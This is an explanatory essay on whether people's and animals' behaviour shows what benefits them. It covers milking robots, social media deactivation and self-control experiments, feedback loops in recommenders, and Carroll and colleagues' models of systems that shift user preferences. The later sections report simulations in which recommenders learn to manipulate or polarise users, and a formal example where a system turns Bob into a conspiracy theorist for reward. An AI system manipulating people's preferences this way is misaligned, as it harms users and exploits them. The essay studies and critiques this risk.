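Robot makers present the cow's choice as the main benefit to her. Lely has advertised that "freedom = happiness", and another manufacturer told Holloway and colleagues that the cow "takes control of her own destiny". The farmers whom the researchers interviewed described their cows as relaxed, happy and "chilled out". These farmers knew their cows well, and some had used both robotic and conventional milking. But the researchers found the robot farms through the manufacturers, who probably didn't recommend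 their least satisfied customers.

A farmer with a conventional parlour took a different view, saying of his neighbours, "they're tricking their cows to milk them, it's not really voluntary". Holloway and colleagues treat the remark as a joke with a serious point. They argue that the robot replaces one kind of control with another, and that the cow is free to choose only as long as she chooses what the system needs. Staff no longer herd the cows, but feed, gates and lighting steer them, sensors record what they do, and staff fetch those that don't come. Some robots give a small electric shock or a puff of air to a cow that lingers after milking.

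In the Dutch barn described earlier, a cow could choose when to be milked within a window of about twelve hours, between the six-hour minimum and the 18-hour limit for fetching. That is more choice than a parlour gives her, but she could not choose whether to be milked at all.

The robot may have helped shape the standard by which people judge it. Heutinck and Driessen, whom Holloway and colleagues quote, argue that the idea of good farming has been changing along with the robot, from caring for animals towards letting them take good care of themselves. A parlour needs a herd that follows a routine, while a robot needs cows that come on their own initiative, so people who work with robots have reason to value initiative in a cow. Freedom may still matter to cows, but the robot does well partly on a measure that became more influential alongside it, so farmers' enthusiasm for freedom is not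 independent evidence that cows benefit.

Technology may also change what the cows want. Kramer and Bovenkerk discuss the view that farm equipment shapes animals' desires as well as their behavior. Calves on one farm had learned to drink from buckets with rubber teats. When they later got in among the lactating cows, they did not try to suckle, but they did follow a farmer carrying a bucket of milk. An observer who saw a calf choose the bucket would learn a good deal about how people had raised it.

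Kramer and Bovenkerk also noticed that most cows did not resist even where they easily could have, for instance by crossing a flimsy fence. They suggest that the cows may be content, or that the system may have shaped them to fit it. Watching the cows on the farm cannot show which explanation is right, because they would walk calmly into the robot either way. Comparing cows with different upbringings would help, as it would for the mink and the pool.

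A cow's want may be worth satisfying even if the farm trained her to have it. Browning and Veit (2025), in *Animal welfare, agency, and animal–computer interaction*, define animal agency as the ability to make choices and control one's surroundings in line with one's needs and preferences. By that definition, the robot gives a cow real control over when she is milked, but none over the link between pellets and milking, which she might have chosen to break. Kramer and Bovenkerk add that a choice between two bland feeds may mean little to a cow who wants something else, and that with robots, people still decide larger matters, such as whether she stays with her calf. They also think her agency may deserve respect even where it adds nothing to her welfare. Someone who agrees could prefer the robot to the parlour without evidence that cows are healthier or happier with it.

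### Compared with what

In a parlour, as Kramer and Bovenkerk describe it, staff drive the cows to a waiting area and close it off. The cows stand there until a place is free, then go in one at a time. A robot spares a cow most of this. It can also take each cup off when that quarter of the udder is empty, whereas a conventional machine removes all four together and may milk some quarters for too long. But a robot usually milks her more often.

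Which system is better depends on the cow. Suppose she gets the same feed in both and dislikes each milking by 2 units, being driven to the parlour and waiting by 3, and walking to the robot by 1. Two parlour milkings a day then add up to 2 × (2 + 3) = 10 units of dislike, and three robot milkings add up to 3 × (2 + 1) = 9, so she is slightly better off with the robot. If the pellets tempt her in a fourth time, the robot total rises to 12 and she would have been better off in the parlour. A high-yielding cow that gets relief from each milking could also benefit from the extra visits to the robot.

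The comparison changes again if buying a robot ends grazing. Holloway and colleagues report that farms with robots more often keep their cows indoors all the time. Cows tested by von Keyserlingk and colleagues pushed an average of 31 kg to get to pasture, so losing it could outweigh anything a cow gains from choosing when to be milked. The German study could not have detected this loss because it included only farms whose cows had no pasture.

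A more demanding comparison is with a barn where cows get all their feed outside the robot and can still go in to be milked when they like. A cow who judges her own interests well would do at least as well there as with the same feed used as bait, because she could make the same visits or skip those worth making only for the pellets. But she might judge badly and leave milk in her udder long enough to cause an infection, so somebody would still have to check her.

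This arrangement would be costly for the farmer. In the trial by Prescott and colleagues, cows came to be milked only about once a day when the robot gave no feed, and less frequent milking means less milk. But a farm need not remove all the feed from the robot. In the AFBI trial, moving most of the additional concentrate to free feeders did not reduce milkings or milk yield.

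## Social media feeds that people use more than they want to

Social media has no separate bait to remove, unlike a milking robot, where a farmer can take out the pellets, because the posts are both what the platform offers and what keeps people scrolling. To find out whether heavy users benefit, researchers have therefore paid people to stay away, given them ways to limit their use, or asked them which posts they want to see.

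### From predictions to a ranking

Brown describes four stages in building a feed. Software first removes or flags posts that break the platform's rules. It then narrows what may be millions of remaining posts to about 500 that might interest the user. Next it scores each post by how likely she is to engage with it. Finally it adjusts the order, for example so that one person's posts don't fill the top of the feed.

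The simplified formula quoted earlier gives weights of 1 to a like, 3 to a comment and 10 to a share, and adds four times the expected dwell time, which is how long the user will look at the post. Suppose dwell time is measured in minutes. A user has a 40 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 4 per cent chance of commenting on it and a 1 per cent chance of sharing it, and she will look at it for six seconds. The photo scores 0.4 + 0.12 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.02. She has a 10 per cent chance of liking a stranger's angry post about politics, a 20 per cent chance of commenting on it and a 5 per cent chance of sharing it, and she will look at it for half a minute. That post scores 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 2 = 3.2, so the feed shows it first, although she is four times as likely to like the photo.

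Real formulas differ between platforms. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. The predictions are based mainly on the past behavior of the user and similar users.

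A platform can record every second of viewing but has little information on whether the viewing was worth the time. A longer session means a more satisfied user if people stop when they have had enough. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that relying on this assumption would mislead even a platform that cared only about its users' happiness. They compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The host would probably have been right to refill a bowl of salad, but this guest was hoping that somebody would take the crisps away.

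### What people ask to be paid to stay away

In the model of the visit, a person opens an app when m + f − c is greater than o, the value of her outside option. Paying her to stay away raises o, so the smallest payment she will accept measures how much m + f − c exceeds o without the payment.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Allcott and three colleagues, participants needed an average of $180 to give up Facebook for a month and said that they missed it, according to the American Economic Association. Yet Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction* that four weeks off Facebook raised an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, a small gain that would move someone from the 50th percentile to roughly the 54th.

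People may have asked for so much money to give up Facebook partly because they wrongly expected to be unhappy without it. A month without it should have corrected that mistake, but they then asked for only $14 to $18 less. They may also have missed things that a well-being survey barely measures, such as news of friends or invitations to events. The price is good evidence that they wanted access to Facebook, but it doesn't show that Facebook made them feel better.

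Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, ran a much larger trial before the 2020 American election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered about a quarter of the users $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for one week, so everyone deactivated and the groups differed only in how long they stayed off and how much they were paid.

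The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. For comparison, they cite an average gain of 0.27 from psychological interventions.

Phone records showed that other apps took up most of the time people had spent on Facebook and all of the time they had spent on Instagram. The trial therefore mostly compared the platforms with other uses of a phone, and provides little evidence of how they compare with an evening spent with friends. It also admitted only people who would leave for $25 a week, or about $100 a month. Many of those who valued Facebook most would have refused, so the trial left them out, much as the Wisconsin dry-off trial left out cows that were reluctant to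 visit the robot.

### Limits that people set for themselves

Staying away entirely is a crude test for someone who would like to spend half an hour a day on Instagram but spends two hours. Economists say she has a self-control problem if she uses it more today than she would have chosen in advance. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) set out to measure how much use comes from such problems. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

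For three weeks, a randomly chosen group could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Because using less had weakened the habit, they still used these apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Participants had predicted this lasting effect quite accurately, but they barely changed their use when they learned of the bonus three weeks before it began.

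The researchers also gave a randomly chosen group the option of setting daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Limits were optional, though the surveys encouraged people to match them to the amount of use they considered ideal. The feature was used by 89 per cent of the group, and 78 per cent set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits into the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. Somebody who expected to stop at the right time anyway would have no reason to pay for it.

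Allcott and colleagues put these results into an economic model to estimate the total effect of self-control problems. They assumed that the limits removed these problems entirely, which makes the direct effect 22 minutes a day. But a person who scrolls less today also wants to scroll a little less tomorrow. Once these later reductions build up, the model predicts that use would fall by 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent. This estimate depends on simplifying assumptions about how demand responds to prices and how quickly habits fade. If the limits removed only some of these problems, the true figure would be higher.

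The average is 48 minutes, but participants vary widely. In their 2026 account of the experiment, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. About 42 per cent did not want to change how much they used their phones. A record of two hours' use a day could come from someone content with that amount or from someone who had meant to stop after an hour.

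The 31 per cent counts as overuse only if a person's plan for tomorrow is a better guide to her welfare than what she then does. Bernheim and Rangel concede that her choices alone cannot show whether it is. The surveys provide some outside evidence for trusting the plan. People in both groups said they used their phones less mindlessly and lost less sleep. The bonus group also found it easier to concentrate, but neither group became significantly happier, less anxious or less depressed.

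To test how strict a limit should be, the app also let some participants override theirs immediately, made others wait two, five or 20 minutes, and didn't let the rest override it at all. If temptation fades quickly, someone who still wants to continue after a few minutes is more likely to stand by that choice later.

### Users who would rather the platform did not exist

Even a person with perfect self-control may use a platform that makes her worse off, because staying away would be worse when her friends are on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this on more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much each student would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everybody else stayed. They then asked how much she would need if the other participating students at her university were also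 paid to leave. Finally, they asked whether she would want all the participants' accounts deactivated, including her own, and what she would pay or need to be paid for it. The researchers said they would carry out the mass deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, so the answers could have real consequences. The table shows the averages for users.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
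|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave if others are paid to leave | $40 | $36 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |

The average user's $59 valuation of TikTok compares using it with being the only one without it. A researcher who asked only the first question would have concluded that TikTok was worth $59 to her. If using TikTok is $28 worse for her than a month in which nobody has it, and being left out is another $59 worse, then being left out is $87 worse than nobody having it. She spends time on TikTok to avoid $59 of that loss. Students without an account would pay an average of $67 to have the others leave, so the platform seems to make people who don't use it worse off.

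The platform's popularity lowers o, just as a worse barn lowers it for a cow, but on social media users lower it for one another, and nobody has to intend it. Time limits would not help, since these students may be making the best choice available to them. When asked why they stayed, users most often cited fear of missing out.

Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with navigation apps to check whether the students simply disliked technology companies or the sight of other people on their phones. The average user did not want navigation apps to disappear. Opinions of the social media platforms also varied among users. By this measure, 64 per cent of TikTok users and 48 per cent of Instagram users were worse off for the platform's existence. In the version published in the *American Economic Review*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) again find that users value both platforms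 when other people's use is fixed, but that the value turns negative once the harm of being left out is included.

### A model of one more post

Kleinberg and colleagues model a conflict within one person, setting aside the effect of other users. A user looks at posts one at a time. Each post is worth v on average to her reflective side and takes time she could have spent on an outside option worth W. After each post, her reflective side remains interested with probability q, and once it loses interest, further posts are worth nothing to it. But each post also has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive side, in which case she goes straight on to the next without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness".

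A session therefore has two parts. In the first she views 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. In the second she has had enough, but views another p/(1 − p) posts on average and loses W on each. The expected number of posts, T, and the expected value of the session to her reflective side, S, are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If S would be negative, she doesn't open the app.

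If W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9, the first part of the session is 10 posts long and worth 5 to her. The table shows what happens as the platform picks more moreish posts and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Posts viewed (T) | Considered value (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (does not open the app) | 0 |

Her use rises by half between the first row and the fourth, while its value to her falls to zero. A platform that tracked only the length of her sessions would record steady improvement until she quit. This may be why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among a platform's heaviest users.

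Longer sessions can also mean that she is better off. If the platform had kept p at zero and raised q to about 0.93 by finding posts that held her considered interest for longer, she would also have viewed 14 posts, but they would have been worth 7 to her instead of 1. The two sessions look the same in the log, as with the two cows that entered the robot for different reasons.

Moreish content can also be good for her. Suppose that funnier videos are both harder to stop watching and more enjoyable on reflection, so v rises from 1.5 by 0.4 for each unit of p. Her considered value is then highest, at 6, when p is 0.5 and she watches 11 videos. A platform that maximised viewing would raise p to about 0.9, where she watches about 19 videos and gains nothing.

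The model assumes the user correctly predicts how long she will be stuck. In the phone experiment, people underestimated their future use by about 4 per cent on average, and some must have been off by more. A user who believes p is 0.8 when it is really 0.9 expects a session worth 1, opens the app and loses 4. Her continued use does not even show that she is better off with the platform than without it.

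It also treats the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones. If impulsive enjoyment also counts towards welfare, the fall from 5 to 1 would be smaller or might disappear.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a platform to find out how moreish its posts are. It can ask people how many posts they want to view. If they say 10 and view 14, the extra four imply that p is 0.8. It can also check whether people open the app less often as their sessions get longer, or insert a break and see how many people leave right away. But it should not simply try to eliminate regretted use, since a user who never opens the app would meet that goal without getting any benefit from the app.

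Offering more choice can make matters worse. If a screen shows five previews and each has a 20 per cent chance of tempting the user, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

Others have proposed that a recommender should sometimes recommend nothing. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) study recommendations of places to go. They consider one rule that allows a suggestion only if it is likely to be worth the trip, and another that allows it only if it is nearly as good as the best option the person could have found alone. They credit Anwar and Hardt with a formal account of how recommenders can exploit the difference between what tempts people and what serves their long-term interests.

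Suppose a restaurant across town is worth 10 to somebody and costs 6 to reach, while a café round the corner is worth 6 and costs 1. The restaurant passes the first rule, with a net value of 4, but the café would have given her 5, so under a strict version of the second rule the software would not suggest the restaurant. Uğurel and Yabe test their rules on simulated travellers because nobody can observe what real travellers would have done without the suggestion. A feed that followed the second rule would have the same difficulty, since it would need to know what else the user could be doing with her evening, and her clicks don't reveal that.

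### Asking users what they want to see

The most direct alternative to inferring what people want from their behavior is to ask them. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues had 806 Twitter users install a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then read all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see more like each one.

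Overall, readers slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter had picked, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection, by 0.18. Twitter's selection contained more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political camps (0.24), and it left readers with a lower opinion of the other side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with its engagement ranking than with a chronological one, so the ranking that increased use also picked political tweets that people said they wanted less.

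Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on the answers. They scored each tweet 1 for a yes, 0 for indifference and −1 for a no, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. These tweets expressed more happiness, less anger and less political hostility than those in Twitter's feed. But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from dropping tweets that attacked the reader's own side. People did not reject hostility in general, since attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The simulated feed also contained fewer tweets from political opponents.

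Other evidence suggests that this depends on the kind of group. Agan and colleagues found that ranking Facebook posts by stated preference showed users fewer posts by people of their own race or religion than ranking by engagement did. Many people may be uncomfortable favouring their own race but think it reasonable to favour their own party.

The small pool of tweets may also explain some of the result. The simulated feed had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked half of them. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from opponents if there had been more of them. In a variant of the simulation, Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile to the other side. This greatly reduced such hostility without showing people more of their own camp. The variant doesn't override users' answers, but it adds the designers'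 view of which posts are better.

Answers can also be idealised. Someone may say they want long articles about climate policy and never finish one. Brown would see such an answer as expressing a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have, and argues that feeds frustrate these desires by learning from behaviour. On a theory that identifies welfare with considered preferences, the answer is then better evidence than the click. A hedonist might say that this person would enjoy the evening more watching cat videos.

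The platform has also influenced the people who give these answers. Users tend to follow accounts that they first saw in their feeds, so even the chronological tweets in the Twitter study partly reflected earlier rankings. Allcott and colleagues point out that adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them, which makes their answers a weak standard.

Platforms rarely have such answers. To use them widely, a platform would have to predict most people's answers, largely from their behaviour, which would bring back some of the original problem. Asking about single posts also cannot detect the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, because a student could honestly say yes to every video in her feed and still wish that TikTok did not exist.

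### What heavy use can still show

Use is still some evidence that a feed benefits people. They value entertainment, which is reason enough to watch a funny video, and they can use a feed more than they intended and still be glad to have it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year, while they cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its users. However, estimates of that value usually take other people's use as given, and they could be considerably lower if they accounted for the harm of being left out.

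Ranking by behaviour also helps people find things they like. The Twitter users did slightly better, by their own ratings, with the engagement ranking than without it, as long as the tweets were not political. Uğurel and Yabe describe a field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings gave shoppers substantially more value than a standard list of bestsellers, though some shoppers gained much more than others.

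People's use of a feed can even reveal tastes that the platform had missed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a large short-video platform that showed videos of celebrities urging viewers to go to bed. The platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent during the campaign week and overall use by 2.18 per cent, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

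Luo and colleagues think the ranking had been showing some viewers fewer celebrity videos than they would have watched, and that the software detected this from their response to the reminders and showed them more. If they are right, the platform learned something true about what these viewers would watch. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the extra viewing could mean either that the videos were worth more to people or that they were harder to stop watching. To find out which, the platform could ask someone who was still watching at three in the morning, the next day, whether she had wanted to stop earlier, or offer her a bedtime limit in the afternoon and see whether she takes it.

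## Recommenders that learn from users they have changed

A feed's record of what people watch depends on what the feed showed them. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, bedtime reminders displaced at most one in 400 of a viewer's daily videos, yet feeds and viewing habits differed for weeks afterwards. The software may have learned tastes that people already had, or the changed feeds may have given them new ones. The same ambiguity arises with any recommender that keeps learning from its users.

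### Two users with the same record

Suppose a video app shows Mia and Tom each 80 football videos and 20 cookery videos in one week in June. Each clicks on 48 of the football videos and 6 of the cookery videos. The table gives invented figures for how likely each of them is to click on each kind of video.

| | Mia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Football, in January | 60% | 20% |
| Football, in June | 60% | 60% |
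| Cookery, in January and June | 30% | 30% |
| Gardening, if the app showed any | 10% | 70% |

Mia has always liked football. Tom hardly cared for it when he joined the app in January, but learned to like it by watching months of football videos. He would like gardening videos even more, but the app has never shown him any. A recommender trained on their June records will send both of them more football.

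Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call this problem algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. It arises when a platform models users' behavior without accounting for the recommendations that influenced it. Keeping the January records would help only a little. They would show that Tom's click rate had tripled, but that could happen without any change in his taste if the app had become better at picking football videos for him.

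Gorman and Armstrong point out in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) that even a complete record of someone's behaviour would not separate what she values from her mistakes in pursuing it. They simulated a recommender that picks one video a day and tries to get the user to watch all of it. One version had information about both her preferences and her weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers, and she finished about 77 per cent of its videos. Another picked the video that best suited her preferences, and she finished 46 per cent. But compared with other things she could have done, the first version left her worse off and the second left her better off. That result depends on their assumption that a cliffhanger adds nothing to her enjoyment.

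People sometimes click for reasons other than taste. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with posts, or avoided doing so, to influence what other people saw. Asking for ratings is only a partial solution. According to *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025), Adomavicius and colleagues found in 2013 that people's ratings of a product shift when they see the system's predicted rating first.

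### What random exposure can recover

The app could learn more by filling a few places in the feed with videos picked at random. Tom would then soon see some gardening videos, and his liking for them would appear in the log.

Finding out whether football videos create a taste for football would take a longer experiment. Suppose the app recruits a large group of new users, half of them like Mia and half like Tom. For six months it shows a random half of the group a lot of football and the others almost none, and then it shows everyone the same football videos. The users who saw a lot of football click on 60 per cent of these videos, and the others click on 40 per cent, the average of Mia's 60 and Tom's original 20. The exposure therefore raised the click rate by 20 percentage points on average.

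The experiment cannot show who changed, because the average would also have risen by 20 points if everybody had come to like football slightly more. It also cannot settle whether the app should now serve the taste Tom had in January or the one he had in June. That is a question about welfare, as it is with the heifer that learns to like the stall.

Luo and colleagues' trial shows how much a little random variation can reveal. They describe an "inaction zone" in which a recommender rarely shows someone a type of video, so it gets few responses to that type and continues to show it rarely. The boost for the reminders could break this pattern. The boost stopped once one reminder had appeared in a viewer's feed, and only 18 per cent of the boosted group saw a reminder. Eight weeks after the campaign, the boosted group's late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher than the comparison group's.

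The mix of recommendations had also changed, with games and anime taking a larger share and books and music a smaller one. The categories that gained most were generally those that fans of celebrity videos had already been getting, which suggests that the software had revised its estimates of what people liked. But viewers had also become more likely to watch its recommendations in almost every category. Luo and colleagues think the software had become better at choosing videos within each category, though they cannot fully rule out that the celebrities had made people more attached to the platform. Random assignment shows that the boost caused the extra viewing, but not whether it revealed existing tastes or created new ones.

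An experimenter also has to keep track of people who leave. *Stay or Stray* (2026) reports that the rate at which users left a commercial music service was closely related to how well the service matched their preferences. If listeners with unusual tastes give up and the experimenter measures only those who remain, the service will seem to suit its listeners better than it does.

### A loop that needs no change in taste

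Chaney and colleagues simulated the feedback loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items arrived at each step, and every user then picked one item based on how much she expected to like it and how high the recommender had ranked it. The researchers compared several common recommendation methods with a random ranking and with an ideal ranking based on each user's true tastes.

Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one of them had chosen. If two people have each watched ten videos and five of those are the same, the overlap is 5/15. Some overlap is desirable, since people with similar tastes should often watch the same things, so the researchers looked for overlap beyond what the ideal ranking produced.

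Training a recommender only once produced a small extra overlap in users' choices, which soon disappeared. Retraining it after every step on all the choices so far made users' choices more alike than the ideal ranking did, under every method except random ranking, without a matching gain in how much users liked what they chose. Users whose choices overlapped most with those of their nearest neighbour generally benefited least from the system.

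The simulation shows that users' behaviour can converge while their tastes remain as different as before. So if a real platform's users all start watching the same things, an observer can't conclude from their viewing records alone that the feed has given them the same tastes.

The loop also distorts tests of new recommenders. Developers often check whether a new system can predict choices that users made under an old one, which favours systems that resemble the old one. One remedy is to give more weight to choices that the old system made unlikely. If the app showed gardening in one place out of 50 and football in one out of two, a click on gardening would count 50 times and a click on football twice. In a preliminary trial, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting made users less alike and better off. But weighting can't correct for videos that the app never shows, or for how the videos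 Tom did see changed him.

### What X's feed did to its users

Real people's opinions do change. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between a chronological and an algorithmic feed. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

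The table shows the effect of each switch in percentage points, compared with users who kept the feed they already had.

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Use X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Share Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Find the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Do not view Ukraine's president favourably | +7.4 | −0.8 |
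| Follow a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts by traditional media. People who saw more posts by conservative activists began following those activists and kept following them after the algorithm was switched off. A recommender that learns from whom people follow would treat these follows as the users' own choices, even though it had introduced users to the accounts.

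However, the two groups already differed before the experiment. People who had chosen the chronological feed over the default may differ in how open they are to persuasion, so the asymmetry does not conclusively prove that the algorithm's effects last. The experiment found no significant effect on party loyalty, hostility towards the other party or well-being. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

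Evidence on entertainment is thinner. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 viewers simulated by a language model browsed a film service that recommended only action and horror. After more than 20 pages, they tended to rate films in those genres higher. This result shows that the software can imitate an effect psychologists have described in people, but it is not independent evidence that people would respond the same way.

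### Why predictable users are worth more

A recommender can gain from changing people's tastes because some tastes are easier to serve than others. Suppose a user with broad interests clicks on half the posts that a feed picks for her, while a fan of one topic clicks on 90 per cent of the posts about it. Showing her twenty posts on that topic would turn her into a fan, but she would click on only 30 per cent of them. The feed would lose 20 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 4 clicks while converting her. It would then get 0.4 more clicks per post than before, so it would recover the loss after another ten posts.

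Software that tries out sequences of posts and keeps the ones that earn the most clicks could learn to create fans without anyone designing it to, as long as it looks more than 30 posts ahead. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes an earlier simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple learning algorithm learned to polarise its users. The researchers had programmed these users to become more extreme when they saw opposing views.

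*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that platforms forecast such effects before they release a new recommender. A neural network learns from past records of what each user saw and chose to estimate her preferences at each step. An assumed rule about how preferences lead to choices is then used to predict her next click from this estimate. The researchers let the new recommender pick posts for a simulated version of her, have the network predict which one she chooses, add that choice to her history and repeat. Many such runs give a forecast of how her preferences would develop.

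The researchers tested the method on simulated users, since nobody can directly observe a real person's true preferences. These users gradually adopted preferences that their feed made convenient. The researchers made users' choices less random in two regions of the preference space, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users' preferences there. One recommender optimized only for the next choice, and another planned ahead. Both shifted users' preferences, but the one that planned ahead shifted them much further and towards a single point.

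The researchers then trained versions with a penalty, which still earned credit for engagement but also for showing items that the user would have valued with her initial preferences, and items that she would have valued with the preferences she would have developed under a random feed. The table shows how the items users chose scored by each of these standards, with higher numbers being better.

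| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next choice only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned ahead looked best by the standard that platforms normally use, the preferences people had at the time. But what people chose was worth nothing by their initial preferences. The penalty fixed most of this problem but reduced engagement by 30 per cent, which a company that sells advertising might not accept.

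Unsurprisingly, the penalised version did well on the standards it was trained to meet. More usefully, the researchers also trained and judged the recommenders using only the learned model of users. The resulting forecasts still ranked the penalised version well above the other, but they put the unpenalised version's total score across the three standards at 7.2, when its true score was 3.4. A platform that relied on the forecasts would have chosen the better recommender but underestimated how bad the other one was.

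The experiment doesn't show how strong this incentive is on real platforms. Carroll and colleagues deliberately set up the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from changing people, and they say that not every real setting will have this property.

### How people would have changed anyway

The penalty treats a random feed as a stand-in for having no recommender. Carroll and colleagues would ideally have compared each user with a version of herself who knew about everything available and could choose from all of it. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they used a random feed, which at least does not select posts to serve a goal.

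But a random feed also influences people. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites evidence that people tend to follow recommendations closely, even random ones. A random feed also reflects what is on the platform, and people who make videos for a living produce more of what earlier recommenders promoted. If half the videos on Tom's app are about football for this reason, a random feed would show him a lot of football, and the penalty would treat the resulting taste as natural.

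Other baselines are possible, such as no app at all or a chronological feed (which partly reflects earlier rankings). Each gives a different estimate of how Tom would have changed.

A more basic objection is that what would have happened anyway need not be good. Ashton and Franklin think it is promising to penalise the wrong kind of shift, but find the random baseline unsatisfactory because it ignores whether users welcome the change. Someone may open a music app hoping to learn to like opera. If she would never have come to like it with a random feed, the penalty discourages the recommender from helping her. Carroll and colleagues accept that their approach will penalise some harmless changes, and intend it as a cautious rule for a platform that does not know which changes are good.

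### Bob and the conspiracy feed

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what a system should aim for, a question that remains even if the system knows exactly how people will change. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

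The Dynamic Reward Markov decision process extends the standard version by adding the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges an outcome. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ. One version of her may therefore value a step at 100 while another values the same step at −100. The problem is called normatively ambiguous when no policy is best according to every version she could become.

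In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. If it shows him the content, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it later does nothing, he returns to his ordinary views. With his ordinary views, Bob values each exposure at −100 and never wants to see any. As a conspiracy theorist, he values each exposure at +100 and always wants more. Doing nothing has a value of 0.

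Suppose the system scores each step by what Bob thinks at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time come closest to it. The first exposure counts −100, because Bob still has his ordinary views, and each later one counts +100. Over H steps, showing him the content every time gives

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

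With a horizon of one step, the total is −100, so the system leaves Bob alone. With two steps it is 0, the same as doing nothing. With three it is 100, and with ten it is 800. For any horizon longer than two steps, the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he approves from the second exposure on.

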